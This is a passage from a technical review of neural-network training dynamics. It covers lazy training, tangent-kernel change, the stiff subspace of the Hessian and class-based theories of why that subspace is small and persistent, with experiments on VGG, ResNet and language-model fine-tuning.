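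Wide students had poor test loss when their output was scaled by 1/√m, which makes wide networks lazy. With 1/m scaling, the test loss stayed close to zero as the students widened. In a further test, students had only 50 neurons and trained on fresh random inputs at every step, so they could not overfit a fixed training set. Lazy students still got stuck at a higher loss than students with small initial weights.

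### An image classifier at eight output scales

To test whether a practical network behaves like the lazy students, Chizat and colleagues trained VGG-11, a standard convolutional network, on CIFAR-10. They subtracted the network's initial output from its output, multiplied the result by α, and trained for 70 epochs under square loss divided by α². They tried eight values of α, from 1 (the ordinary setting) to 10⁷. As α grew, accuracy dropped substantially and then plateaued. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) still describes output scale as a setting that can make the same finite network train lazily or not.

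The experiments measured laziness by the stability of activations. A ReLU neuron is on for a given image if its input is positive and off otherwise. Stability is the share of neuron–image pairs that are in the same state after training as at initialisation, computed on the test images and averaged over layers. If neurons were on half the time and training left their final states unrelated to their initial ones, stability would be about 50%, not zero.

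A stability near 100% is strong evidence of laziness but not proof. Even when no neuron switches, the output is a product of several layers' weights, which can depart from its linearisation. For example, the model h = uv has no neurons to switch, yet its kernel more than doubled when training started from (1, 0).

Chizat and colleagues then tried to improve the performance of lazy networks by widening them. They multiplied the number of channels in each layer by eight for VGG-11 and by seven for ResNet-18, set α to 10⁷, trained with cross-entropy, and checked that average stability was 100%. The table compares these runs with ordinary training and with two published linear methods that use fixed image features.

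| Method on CIFAR-10 | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet, linearised | 55.0% | 56.7% |
| Wide VGG-11, linearised | 61.0% | 61.7% |
| Fixed features designed in advance | not given | 82.3% |
| Random features | not given | 84.2% |
| Wide VGG-11, ordinary training | 99.9% | 89.7% |
| Wide ResNet, ordinary training | 99.4% | 91.0% |

Linearisation lowered test accuracy by 34 percentage points for the ResNet and 28 points for VGG-11. Chizat and colleagues accept that these architectures become lazy in the limit of infinite width, but argue that the networks that perform well are far from that limit.

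### Poor conditioning as another explanation

The linearised networks also did badly on their own training data, which is odd for models with so many parameters. Chizat and colleagues attributed this to the eigenvalues of the tangent kernel of VGG-11 at initialisation. For 500 images and ten outputs, the kernel has 5,000 eigenvalues. The largest 0.2% were about ten times larger than the next, and the rest fell roughly as 1/i, where i is the rank.

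A linearised model learns each pattern at a rate proportional to its eigenvalue, so the pattern ranked 1,000th takes about 90 times as long to learn as the one ranked 11th. A larger step size cannot make up the difference, because the largest eigenvalue limits the step size. Images of random pixels gave a similar spectrum, which suggests that the spectrum's shape comes from the architecture rather than the photographs.

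The accuracies of 56.7% and 61.7% are therefore partly due to slow optimisation, and better-conditioned linearised networks can reach higher accuracy. Chizat and colleagues cite one by Arora and co-workers that reached 77.4% without data augmentation, using an architecture designed to avoid the problem. This is still below ordinary training, but because the architectures differ, we can't attribute the remaining gap to linearity alone.

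Conditioning matters less to the question of whether ordinary training is lazy. The ordinary networks fitted over 99% of their training images, while the linearised ones fitted at most 61%, so the ordinary networks did not follow the linearised path, regardless of why linearised training was slow.

At step 0, the top 0.2% of the kernel's 5,000 eigenvalues amounts to ten eigenvalues, which is also the number of classes. Under square loss, the Gauss–Newton part of the Hessian therefore already has ten clearly separated stiff directions before training.

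### How fast the tangent kernel changes

Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, measured the kernel throughout ordinary training. Their main experiments used ResNet20, a small residual network, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They defined the distance between kernels at two different times as one minus the cosine similarity of the two matrices. This distance is unaffected by overall growth, so K and 2K are at distance zero.

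The kernel changed rapidly for the first two to three epochs, then at a slower, roughly constant rate. Standard training schedules lower the step size partway through, which could itself slow the kernel's change, but a repeat of the experiment with a constant step size showed the same pattern. Other residual networks and a six-layer convolutional network behaved similarly.

They also tested how much this early change reduced the final error. They trained the network normally up to a chosen epoch, linearised it around its current parameters, and trained only that linear model from then on. Waiting three or four epochs before linearising cut the final error to a third or less of what linearising at initialisation gave. Waiting 30 to 90 epochs out of 200 matched the accuracy of normal training. This doesn't prove that the later part of normal training is lazy, since two different functions can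 have the same error rate and the kernel was still changing.

Large steps only partly explain the early departure from linearity. When Fort and colleagues compared the linear model with normal training at a very low step size, the normal network still performed better, but only if the comparison began in the first few epochs.

### A simple linear model in the first thousand steps

The rapid early change in the kernel seems hard to reconcile with *The Surprising Simplicity of the Early-Time Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks* (Hu, Xiao and colleagues, 2020), which proves that a two-layer network trained with square loss at first makes almost the same predictions as a model that is linear in the input and one extra feature, which depends on the input's length. This model is much simpler than the linearised network, which is linear only in the parameters. The agreement lasts for a number of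 steps proportional to d log d/η, where d is the input dimension and η is the step size. With activation functions such as tanh, the result only requires the width to grow slightly faster than d.

In an experiment with 50-dimensional inputs and 256 hidden neurons, the losses of the network and the linear model were indistinguishable for 1,000 steps. The linear model then stopped improving, while the network kept improving. Hu and colleagues found similar agreement, again for about 1,000 steps, when they trained a fully connected and a convolutional network with four hidden layers on CIFAR-10 images of cats and horses, shrunk to 8 × 8 pixels.

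The set-ups differ enough that the two findings may describe different networks. Both could also hold in one run, because they measure different things. Hu and colleagues bound the largest eigenvalue of the difference between the network's initial kernel and the linear model's kernel. They point out that a bound on the sum of all squared entries would be too weak for their proof. So the two kernels can agree on their leading patterns while differing on many minor ones.

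The kernel distance used by Fort and colleagues sums over all entries, so it can reflect changes in the minor patterns. Early predictions depend mostly on the leading patterns, which the network learns first, so they could match a linear model's even while the kernel distance grows. This also fits the poor final accuracy of networks linearised at initialisation, since a linear model that is accurate for 1,000 steps can still be inadequate for the whole run.

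### Step size and the spectrum of the kernel

In *Spectral Evolution and Invariance in Linear-width Neural Networks*, Wang, Engel and colleagues (2023) trained the same network in different ways. The network had one hidden layer of 1,500 neurons and learned from 2,000 synthetic examples with 1,000 inputs each. As a lazy benchmark, they fitted the same data using the initial tangent kernel.

| Training method | Step size | Kernel spectrum after training | Test error |
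|---|---|---|---|
| Full-batch gradient descent | 5.0 | unchanged | 0.364 |
| SGD | 0.1 | unchanged | 0.369 |
| SGD | 22 | one new outlier | 0.238 |
| Adam | 0.092 | heavy tail of large eigenvalues | 0.211 |
| Lazy benchmark | none | fixed | 0.319 |

Increasing SGD's step size 220-fold took the network from performing worse than the lazy benchmark to performing better. At intermediate step sizes, an outlier eigenvalue appeared only above a threshold, and its eigenvector then aligned with the training labels. Under square loss, such an outlier corresponds to a stiff direction that was not distinct at step 0.

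An unchanged spectrum is weaker evidence of laziness than an unchanged kernel. Wang and colleagues proved that the kernel barely changes over any fixed number of gradient-descent steps if the network and dataset are large and the step size stays constant as they grow. They proved only that the overall distribution of eigenvalues is preserved over whole runs, and they say that a deeper analysis is needed to decide whether such a network is lazy.

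They found a similar progression in a small convolutional network trained to distinguish two CIFAR-10 classes. Gradient descent left the kernel's spectrum unchanged and reached 79% test accuracy. SGD produced a heavier tail and reached 84%, and Adam produced a still heavier tail and reached 86.4%. No new outliers appeared, because this network already had some at initialisation, as VGG-11 did. A heavy tail does not guarantee good results, since one of their synthetic networks developed heavy-tailed weights and predicted worse than a constant guess.

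The kernel's eigenvectors can also keep turning at the edge of stability. Jiang, Cohen and Li (2025), in *Understanding the Evolution of the Neural Tangent Kernel*, studied this with full-batch gradient descent and square loss. They measured how well the kernel K matches the vector of training targets y:

kernel–target alignment = yᵀKy / (‖y‖²‖K‖_F)

where ‖K‖_F is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The value is high when the targets lie along the kernel's dominant eigenvectors. In a four-layer network trained on about 2,000 images from two CIFAR-10 classes, larger step sizes gave higher final alignment, even though every run stopped at roughly the same loss.

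Most of the increase in alignment came while sharpness was falling. Alignment rose by 0.029 over six steps of falling sharpness, then fell by 0.021 over the next 15 steps as sharpness rose. A small vision transformer showed the same link, with smaller changes. The kernel in such runs does not settle permanently, although these oscillations may be small compared with its change in the first epochs.

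### Width and parameterisation

Most networks use the standard parameterisation, in which the random initial weights are scaled to each layer's number of inputs and every layer has the same step size. According to infinite-width theory, the step size must shrink in proportion to 1/n as the width n grows, or training becomes unstable. With steps that small, the changes in hidden activations shrink as 1/√n, which makes wide networks lazy. In practice, however, the best step size often shrinks only as 1/√n, and the networks continue to learn new features.

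Haas, Bordt and colleagues (2025), in *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Large Learning Rates under Standard Width Scaling*, explain this by the choice of loss. Under square loss, the derivative of the loss with respect to an output is the error, so outputs that grow too large produce ever larger gradients. Under cross-entropy, the derivative is the predicted probability minus the target, which always lies between −1 and 1, so the class scores can grow without bound as the network widens while the hidden layers remain stable. With cross-entropy and steps proportional to 1/√n, the changes in hidden activations do not shrink with width, except in the first layer.

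Theory predicts that a 64-fold increase in width, from 256 to 16,384 neurons, will shrink the largest stable step size for SGD 64-fold under square loss but only eightfold under cross-entropy in deep networks. Haas and colleagues trained fully connected networks up to 16,384 neurons wide and language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, and the stability limits under SGD closely followed these predictions.

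*Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics* (2026) offers the simpler explanation that practical networks have finite width and take larger steps than the theory allows. Haas and colleagues tested two finite-width effects and found that neither could explain why the large steps remain stable. They measured changes in activations rather than distance from a linearised model, but activations that change substantially at every width are incompatible with the lazy limit.

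Their result limits how far the theory of the stiff subspace applies in practice. Under square loss, the theory clearly predicts high overlap between the start and end of training, and wide networks in the standard parameterisation do become lazy. Neither conclusion follows for cross-entropy, the loss used to train language models and most classifiers.

Depth can also push a network towards laziness. Dey, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't be lazy*, compared ways of scaling the contribution of each block in deep transformers, including CompleteP, which they designed to keep every layer out of the lazy regime. With 179 layers, CompleteP reached a validation loss of 2.330, compared with 2.386 and 2.417 for the two alternatives. With 32 layers, the differences were smaller (2.286, compared with 2.302 and 2.326). These results are consistent with laziness harming performance more as depth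 grows, but the losses don't measure laziness itself.

### Fine-tuning

A pretrained model may need only a small change to learn a new task, so fine-tuning is a more promising place to look for lazy training. Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues tested this on RoBERTa, a 125-million-parameter language model, in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026). They fine-tuned it with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them, and they penalized movement away from the starting point with strength λ.

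On a sentiment task, the outputs of the fine-tuned model and its linearised version were 2.79 apart without a penalty, and accuracy was 91.6%. With a penalty of λ = 10, the distance fell to 2.30 and accuracy to 91.2%. At λ = 50, they fell to 1.71 and 89.3%. A strong penalty therefore brought the model closer to its linearisation with little loss of accuracy until λ became very large. At λ = 0.1, however, the distance was 3.40, larger than with no penalty. The distances are hard to interpret without the total change that fine-tuning made to the outputs, since 2.79 could be small or large by comparison.

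Rahimi Afzal and colleagues acknowledge, citing Malladi and co-workers, that fine-tuning is not always close to linear without the penalty. By contrast, *Curvature-Guided LoRA* (2026) cites empirical support for the linear approximation in pretrained language models, and *Where You Backpropagate Matters* (2026) reports support from its own check on LLaMA-3-8B.

Wang and colleagues found signs that training was not lazy when they fine-tuned BERT, another language model, with SGD. They tracked the kernel formed from the last hidden layer's activations, which is one part of the tangent kernel. Its largest eigenvalue fell and then rose, and the matching eigenvector became more closely aligned with the new labels. Fine-tuning can evidently change a model's features within a few epochs, so researchers have to check whether it is lazy for each model and method.

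### From kernel change to Hessian overlap

As of late 2026, the evidence suggests that networks trained from random initialisation are not generally lazy. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026), a review, concludes that practical networks often operate far from the lazy limit. Training can be close to lazy with very small steps, a large output scale, or a starting point late in training.

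The late starting point matters most for the stiff subspace, because its overlap with the final stiff subspace could be low when measured from step 0 but high when measured from step 100. If every stiff direction turns by 70° before step 100 and by another 15° afterwards, the overlap between step 100 and the end is cos² 15° ≈ 0.93. The overlap between step 0 and the end ranges from about 0.01 to 0.33, depending on whether the later turn continues the earlier one or partly undoes it.

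However, the timing doesn't quite match. Gur-Ari and colleagues found that the stiff subspace persists from about step 100, whereas the rapid phase that Fort and colleagues observed would last roughly 800 to 1,200 steps on CIFAR-10 at a batch size of 128. The networks differed, so the kernel may have settled sooner in Gur-Ari and colleagues' networks. It is also possible that the stiff subspace persists while the kernel is still changing, as it did in the model h = uv when training started from (10, 10).

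The stiff direction can also turn while the kernel ends at its starting value. If the same model starts at (1.27, −0.79), where its output is −1, and is trained towards a target of 1, gradient flow takes it to (1.27, 0.79). The kernel u² + v² is 2.24 at both ends, but the overlap between the initial and final stiff directions of the Gauss–Newton part is only 0.2. The kernel contains the inner products of the outputs' gradients with one another, but not their directions in parameter space. Kernel measurements alone therefore cannot determine how much of the stiff subspace remains after training.

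None of these experiments measured both the change in the tangent kernel and the overlap of the Hessian's top eigenvectors in the same run. Jiang and colleagues tracked the kernel's eigenvectors and sharpness, but not the Hessian's eigenvectors. Fort and colleagues came closest by measuring a proxy for the overlap. For each class, they averaged the gradient of that class's score over many examples. Earlier work had found that these average gradients approximately span the stiff subspace. They then computed the cosine between each class's average gradient at one epoch and at another, and averaged the cosines over classes.

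The average gradients and the kernel both changed quickly until about the fifth epoch, then gradually stopped changing. This is what we would expect if overlap were low when measured from step 0 and high when measured from a later step. The evidence that the subspace is stable later is stronger than the evidence that it changes early, because a low cosine could also mean that the average gradients had rotated within an unchanged subspace.

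## Theories of why the stiff subspace is small and persistent

The lazy-training bound assumes a gap in the Hessian's spectrum but does not explain why the gap tends to come after about C eigenvalues, or why the stiff subspace persists in networks whose tangent kernel changes a lot. Most explanations start from the class labels, and the simplest takes only a few lines of algebra.

### A two-class model with an exact solution

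Gur-Ari and colleagues considered two equally common classes of data with d coordinates. Every example of class 1 equals μ₁ and every example of class 2 equals μ₂, where μ₁ and μ₂ are perpendicular unit vectors. The classifier has no hidden layer and one weight vector per class, θ₁ and θ₂, so it has 2d parameters. The score of class y on input x is θ_y·x.

Under cross-entropy, the loss depends only on two margins, a and b, by which the correct score exceeds the wrong one:

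a = (θ₁ − θ₂)·μ₁ and b = (θ₂ − θ₁)·μ₂

L = ½ log(1 + e^(−a)) + ½ log(1 + e^(−b))

A parameter change that keeps both margins fixed does not change the loss. Adding the same vector to θ₁ and θ₂ keeps the margins fixed, which gives d flat directions. Changing θ₁ − θ₂ in a direction orthogonal to μ₁ and μ₂ does too, which gives another d − 2. The Hessian therefore has 2d − 2 flat directions and rank 2. When d = 1,000, there are 1,998 flat directions out of 2,000. The gradient has no component along any flat direction, so it always lies in the span of the other two, u₁ = (μ₁, −μ₁) and u₂ = (μ₂, −μ₂).

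Late in training both margins are large, and log(1 + e^(−a)) is close to e^(−a). The rest follows in four steps:

1. The gradient is ½(−e^(−a)u₁ + e^(−b)u₂).
2. Under gradient flow with step size η, the margin a grows at the rate ηe^(−a), because u₁ has squared length 2 and is perpendicular to u₂.
3. The solution is a = log(ηt + c₁), where c₁ depends on the starting point. The margin b has the same form with a constant c₂.
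4. The curvature along u₁ is e^(−a) = 1/(ηt + c₁), and along u₂ it is 1/(ηt + c₂).

Both nonzero eigenvalues fall as 1/(ηt), and the gradient approaches (u₂ − u₁)/(2ηt). The stiff subspace never moves, and the gradient never leaves it.

These results depend on strong assumptions. The model's classes have no internal spread, their means are perpendicular, and the scores are linear in the parameters, so J is constant and persistence follows from counting flat directions. The sharpness is about 1/(ηt), which is far below the stability limit of 2/η after the first few steps, so the model has no edge of stability. Gur-Ari and colleagues present the model as an illustration, not a definitive explanation. In their real networks, the largest eigenvalue also fell late in training, but the curves were too rough to test for a 1/t decay.

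The exactly flat bulk matters most for the gradient's alignment with the stiff subspace. On a quadratic loss with small steps, the gradient drifts towards soft directions, but it can't do so here because the soft directions have no slope. This argument no longer applies when each class has some spread, because the bulk then has small nonzero curvatures. Gur-Ari and colleagues simulated this case with d = 1,000 and a standard deviation of 0.02 per coordinate, which puts a typical example about 0.63 from its class mean. The gradient still moved into the stiff subspace. They left the analysis of this case to later work.

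### Why C directions, and sometimes C − 1

With C perpendicular class means, C(C − 1) directions are not flat, or 90 for ten classes. Gur-Ari and colleagues remark that C of these come to dominate during training. A symmetric case shows how. If all the parameters start at zero, every example always has the same probability q of its correct class, and the wrong classes share the remaining 1 − q equally. The nonzero eigenvalues of the Hessian are then

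- q(1 − q)/(C − 1), which occurs C times;
- (1 − q)/(C(C − 1)), which occurs C(C − 2) times.

Ten of the 90 eigenvalues are Cq times as large as the other 80, where C = 10 is the number of classes and q is the probability the model gives the correct class. Before training, q = 1/C and all 90 are equal. The ratio rises to five when q reaches 0.5 and approaches ten as q approaches 1. Each of the ten directions raises the correct score on one class's examples and lowers the wrong scores equally. The gradient lies in the span of these directions from the first step, before their eigenvalues become outliers in the Hessian's spectrum.

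This also affects the overlap between the start and end of training, because the top ten directions are not well defined at step 0. Ten directions chosen at random from the 90 would have an expected overlap of only 0.11 with the final stiff subspace. The model is linear in its parameters, so this is another case where lazy training under cross-entropy does not guarantee a high overlap.

Adding a bias to each class score explains why the count is sometimes C − 1. In the two-class model with equal margins, the biases make the curvature along u₁ + u₂ three times the curvature along u₁ − u₂ (with the bias entries included in both vectors). Moving along the stiffer direction raises class 1's score on every input, which helps one class as much as it hurts the other, so the gradient lies entirely along the less stiff direction. The alignment is therefore 0 for k = C − 1 = 1 and 1 for k = C = 2.

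With more classes, Gur-Ari and colleagues found C − 1 large eigenvalues, where C is the number of classes, and a smaller positive one whose eigenvector aligned with the gradient. In their MNIST network, the gradient was less concentrated and spread across all of the top ten eigenvectors.

### Grouping gradients by class

We also need to look for this structure in measured gradients, because examples within a real class vary and real networks have hidden layers. Under cross-entropy, the Gauss–Newton part of the Hessian is a weighted sum of terms gᵢgᵢᵀ, one for each pairing of an example with a possible label. Here gᵢ is the gradient of the loss for that example and label, and the term's weight is the probability the network assigns to the label.

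In *Traces of Class/Cross-Class Structure Pervade Deep Learning Spectra* (2020), Papyan sorts such gradients by the example's true class and the label used to compute them. Averaging each group gives cross-class means, and averaging those over the wrong labels gives one class mean for each true class. A sum of squares always splits into the squares of the group averages and the spread around them, so the Gauss–Newton part splits too:

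- a between-class term, built from the C class means, with rank at most C;
- the spread of the cross-class means around their class mean;
- the within-class spread of individual examples around their cross-class mean.

Gradients computed with the correct label form a separate term. Papyan attributes the top C eigenvectors to the between-class term. In the symmetric model above, the class means point along the ten stiff directions, and the spread of the cross-class means produces the other 80 eigenvalues.

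Papyan attributes the outliers in the spectrum to the class means. The means can exist without producing visible outliers, either because they are too small or because the number of classes, C, exceeds the number of features in the layer. The second case could matter for language models, whose vocabularies are usually larger than the width of their layers.

Fort and Ganguli grouped the derivatives of the class scores instead. They had observed that the gradients of one score point in similar directions on different images. Their model therefore writes the gradient of score k on each example as a shared vector cₖ plus a residual, and draws both from Gaussian distributions. If the shared part has four times the variance of the residual, two gradients of the same score have a typical cosine of 4/5. They drop the part of the Hessian that contains second derivatives of the network, and get

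H ≈ Σₖₗ cₖĀₖₗcₗᵀ + a term from the residuals

where Ā is the C × C average of A over the examples. Fort and Ganguli describe C outliers, but every row of Ā sums to zero, so the shared term has rank at most C − 1. Random matrix theory predicts that its eigenvalues stand out as long as they are large compared with the noise. If the noise grows, the bulk spreads and swallows them.

In the same model, the gradient's component along cₖ is proportional to the average error in score k. When the clusters are tight, these components dominate, so the gradient aligns with the stiff subspace. However, in a network with output biases, that average error is also the derivative of the loss with respect to the k-th bias, so it goes to zero once the biases settle. The gradient must then come from the residuals, which the model treats as noise. The model explains the number of outliers better than it explains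 alignment. It also doesn't explain why the cₖ would persist, because they are random draws.

### A theorem for Gaussian mixtures

Ben Arous, Gheissari and colleagues (2024), in *High-dimensional SGD Aligns with Emerging Outlier Eigenspaces*, proved a form of alignment during training for classes that do have spread. Their first setting has these ingredients:

- **Data:** C Gaussian clusters in d dimensions, one per class, with linearly independent means of length 1 and variance σ² in each coordinate.
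- **Classifier:** one weight vector per class and no hidden layer, trained with cross-entropy and a penalty on large weights.
- **Training:** SGD from a random start, with a fresh example at each step and a step size of order 1/d.
- **Hessian:** an average over a separate test set, whose size is at least a constant times d.

The theorem holds when σ² is below some constant. After a number of steps proportional to d, each class's weight vector lies almost entirely in the span of the top C eigenvectors of its own d × d block of the Hessian, and it stays there for the rest of the run. The relative error is of order ε + σ², where ε can be made arbitrarily small by waiting for more steps. This happens with probability tending to 1 as d grows.

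The proof shows that the weight vectors and the Hessian blocks all lie close to the span of the class means. Since that span depends only on the data, the blocks have their stiff directions from the start, and training moves the weights into them. Ben Arous and colleagues illustrate this with ten classes, d = 1,000 and σ² = 0.1. At that noise level, a typical example is a distance of about 10 from its class mean, which has length 1.

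The theorem differs somewhat from what Gur-Ari and colleagues measured because it concerns the weights rather than the gradient. It also treats one block of the Hessian at a time, so it doesn't give the number of outliers in the full matrix.

The second setting needs a hidden layer. Clusters at μ and −μ belong to one class and clusters at ν and −ν to the other, so no flat boundary can separate them. The network has K ReLU neurons, with K at least 4, and the alignment differs between its layers:

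- In the first layer, each neuron's weight vector aligns with the top two eigenvectors of its own block, close to the span of μ and ν.
- In the second layer, the K output weights align with the top four eigenvectors of their block. These lie close to the span of the hidden layer's responses to the four cluster centres.

The hidden responses change as the first layer learns, so the stiff subspace of the second layer changes too. In a simulation with K = 20, the second-layer block had one outlier at the start, because ReLU outputs are never negative. After training, it had four. The four-dimensional subspace that emerges depends on the random start and the path of training. So the theory predicts high overlap from step 0 in the one-layer classifier, but not in the second layer of this network.

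SGD sometimes settles on a poor classifier that misses some of the clusters. The second layer then has fewer than four outliers, and its weights align with those. So alignment doesn't show that training has succeeded.

There are four outliers here but only two labels, whereas Gur-Ari and colleagues found two outliers after relabelling ten digits as even or odd. The results don't contradict each other, because the four outliers are in a single layer's block of the Hessian and the two are in the full Hessian. But they suggest that the number of outliers can depend on which clusters a layer keeps apart, as well as on the number of labels.

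### How fast the class gradients turn

Liao and Kyrillidis propose an explanation for why the stiff subspace persists. Let g be the average gradient over all training examples, and g_c the average over the examples of class c. With C classes, the differences g_c − g sum to zero when weighted by class size, so they span at most C − 1 dimensions. In the two small networks whose stiff subspace stabilised, this span had an overlap close to 1 with the top C − 1 eigenvectors of the covariance matrix of the per-example gradients. Those eigenvectors overlapped almost perfectly with the top C − 1 eigenvectors of the Hessian.

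The connection to Papyan's class means follows from the fact that an example's gradients under every possible label, each weighted by the predicted probability of that label, sum to zero. The weighted average over wrong labels therefore points opposite to the gradient under the correct label. Liao and Kyrillidis use this to show that Papyan's C class means span the same space as ordinary class gradients in which each example is weighted by the predicted probability of its correct class. Dropping the weights changes the span only slightly if gradients vary little within a class. Subtracting the full gradient g then removes the surplus dimension, which is weak in their networks because g is much shorter than the class gradients.

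To see how fast the span turns, let H_c be the Hessian computed from class c alone. Under gradient flow, g_c changes at the rate −H_c g and g at the rate −Hg, so each difference g_c − g changes at the rate (H − H_c)g. Only the part of this change that points out of the span can turn it. With P the projector onto the span, their theorem states that

‖dP/dt‖² ≤ (4/s²) · [(C − 1)‖(I − P)Hg‖² + Σ‖(I − P)H_c g‖²]

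where the sum runs over C − 1 classes and s is the smallest singular value of the matrix whose rows are C − 1 of the differences. If the span matches the stiff subspace, I − P keeps only bulk directions. Small bulk curvature then makes the right-hand side small, and the span turns slowly.

A second theorem bounds these terms by the bulk curvature. When no class Hessian has negative curvature, ‖(I − P)H‖ is at most 2√(ε‖H‖), where ε is the largest curvature outside the span. This bound is weak because of the square root. If the bulk curvature is 1% of the sharpness, the bound is 20% of the sharpness, and a bound of 2% requires a bulk curvature of 0.01%. Liao and Kyrillidis also measured the terms of the first theorem and found that, after the initial period of training, s was much larger than the terms that turn the span.

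The account doesn't prove that the span matches the stiff subspace. The paper lists this as an open question, along with why the top eigenvalues separate from the bulk. The theorem also assumes gradient flow, while the experiments used SGD. Neither a slow rate of turning nor a low value of the instability metric guarantees high overlap over a long run.

The bound also fails if the network fits two classes perfectly while others still have errors. The gradients of those two classes are then zero, so both differences equal −g and s drops to zero.

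The assumptions visibly fail in the network with batch normalisation, whose spectrum has no clear gap and whose stiff subspace did not settle. In that network, the span overlapped with the top C − 1 Hessian eigenvectors by only about 0.6. Liao and Kyrillidis leave explaining this failure to future work.

Even where the account explains why a subspace persists, that subspace need not contain the gradient. In the two-class softmax model with equal margins, g₁ − g points along u₁ + u₂, which is perpendicular to the full gradient. The C − 1 most persistent directions can therefore differ from the direction of descent, so a theory that explains their persistence may not explain where descent goes.

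### The structure of a single layer

Some of the Hessian's structure comes from how a layer multiplies its inputs by its weights, whatever the labels are. For one example with layer input x, the Hessian with respect to that layer's weights is exactly M ⊗ xxᵀ. Here M contains the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the layer's m outputs, and the Kronecker product ⊗ replaces each entry of M by that entry times the matrix xxᵀ. *Dissecting Hessian* conjectures that one can average the two factors separately:

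average of (M ⊗ xxᵀ) ≈ (average of M) ⊗ (average of xxᵀ)

Each eigenvector of the right-hand side is a product of an eigenvector of one factor and an eigenvector of the other. A layer that follows a ReLU receives no negative inputs, so their average x̄ is large compared with their variation. Across the layers tested, the squared cosine between x̄ and the top eigenvector of the input factor averaged 0.997, and the contribution of x̄ averaged 12 times that of the variation. The stiff directions of a layer are therefore close to uᵢ ⊗ x̄, where the uᵢ are the top eigenvectors of the average M.

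The number of classes, C, affects the dimension of the stiff subspace through M. For a wide two-layer network with random weights and Gaussian inputs, *Dissecting Hessian* proves that the average M for the first layer has rank approximately C − 1, and that the second layer's weights determine the top eigenvectors of this average. On real data, the gap after about C eigenvalues appeared at initialisation and after training on true labels, but not after training on random labels. However, Gur-Ari and colleagues found ten large eigenvalues with shuffled labels, though in the full Hessian of a different network.

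Batch normalisation makes the average input zero, so in this picture the input factor no longer has a single dominant direction. This may explain why *Dissecting Hessian* found that the outliers, the overlap between networks and the product form of the eigenvectors all became weaker with batch normalisation. In the network where Liao and Kyrillidis's account failed, batch normalisation comes after the ReLU, so it would also centre the next layer's input, although the max-pooling in between restores some positive average. Nobody has tested whether this caused the failure.

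The separate averaging remains a conjecture, and the theorem about M covers only random weights in fully connected networks.

### Decaying correlations in the data

Training can also follow a low-dimensional path without class labels. Mao, Griniasty and colleagues (2025), in *An Analytical Characterization of Sloppiness in Neural Networks*, start from the observation that networks with 0.6 to 50 million weights follow similar paths when one tracks their predictions instead of their weights. Fifty dimensions preserved 98% of the structure of the distances between these predictions. Linear models trained on the same images followed similar paths, so Mao and colleagues analysed linear regression.

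In linear regression, the errors after t steps are (I − ηK)ᵗ times the initial errors, where K is the matrix of inner products between inputs, divided by the number of examples. For images, text and sound, K's eigenvalues fall off roughly exponentially. Mao and colleagues assume this decay and calculate how the errors vary across runs with different random starts.

The spread due to the targets is low-dimensional however long training lasts. If the largest eigenvalue of K is 10,000 times the smallest, their bound limits the variance along the 11th direction to about 5% of that along the first, and they find that the variance actually decays about twice as fast. The spread due to the random initial weights needs more dimensions as training goes on. Paths are therefore simplest when the initial weights are small compared with the weights that generated the targets.

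The Hessian of linear regression is constant, and its stiff directions are the dominant directions of the input data. This explains why the stiff subspace persists, without appealing to classes, but it doesn't explain the gap after C eigenvalues, because eigenvalues that decay exponentially have no distinct gap. The explanation fits the long tail that Bauer and colleagues found in the bulk better than it fits the outliers. It also doesn't explain why the gradient aligns with the stiff subspace, since in linear regression with small steps the gradient leaves that subspace.

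### Update subspaces fixed at the start

In some networks, the initial weights determine where training goes. *Emergent Low-Rank Training Dynamics in MLPs with Smooth Activations* (Xu, Yaras and colleagues, 2026) studies a two-layer network with d inputs and C outputs, in which full-batch gradient descent on the square loss trains only the first layer. That layer's initial weight matrix W is a small multiple of a matrix with perpendicular columns, and the inputs are whitened (uncorrelated and of equal variance).

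With small initial weights, a smooth activation function is nearly linear, so the first gradient is approximately a constant times

W₂ᵀYXᵀ

where W₂ holds the fixed second-layer weights, Y the targets and X the inputs. This matrix has rank at most C. Xu and colleagues prove that, given some assumptions about how the gradient shrinks, nearly all later changes to the first layer act on a fixed subspace of 2C input directions. For ten classes and 784 pixels, that leaves 764 directions in which the weights barely change.

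Of the 2C directions, C are the directions of YXᵀ, which for class labels are the sums of the inputs in each class. These depend only on the data. The other C come from the initial weights combined with W₂, and differ from run to run.

In four-layer networks, the same construction accounted for most of the weight changes under cross-entropy, with ordinary correlated inputs and mini-batches. It accounted for less of the change with the optimisers Adam and Muon. The updates were less concentrated with ReLU activations. Xu and colleagues also built the subspaces into the architecture of a network trained on FashionMNIST. This network had 40,400 parameters and nearly matched a full network with 1.85 million, while a version with random subspaces did much worse.

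These subspaces are larger than the stiff subspace. If the layer has as many neurons as inputs, the main block of weight changes has 2C × 2C entries, or 400 for ten classes. The theorem also describes where the weights move, not which Hessian eigenvectors persist, so the stiff directions could still rotate within a fixed update subspace.

### Overlap that is not a memory of initialisation

Under several of these explanations, data and architecture alone can make the stiff subspaces at the start and end of a run overlap, even if the trained weights do not depend on the particular initial weights. The table compares this overlap with the overlap between separate runs, in models where one can calculate both. In the last row, the network is h = uv with a target of 1, and the two runs start at (u, v) = (10, 0) and (0, 10).

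| Model | Start and end of one run | Start of one run and end of another |
|---|---|---|
| Two-class softmax without biases, k = 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Linear regression, any k with a gap | 1 | 1 |
| First layer with exact Kronecker structure and a dominant average input, k = m | 1 | 1 |
| h = uv, k = 1 | 0.9996 | 0 |

Only h = uv retains information about its initial weights. Both runs are lazy and preserve their stiff directions, but these directions differ between the runs.

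For a hidden layer, the overlap to expect without memory depends on k. At k = m, the eigenvectors uᵢ span every output direction, so two networks' subspaces differ only through their average inputs, and the overlap is the squared cosine between those averages. A cosine of 0.9 gives an overlap of 0.81. At k = C − 1, the overlap also depends on which uᵢ each network has. The first layer of Gur-Ari and colleagues' MNIST network has 100 outputs, so if the two networks' nine output directions were unrelated, the expected overlap would be 0.09. This is 784 times the chance overlap for a layer with 78,400 weights.

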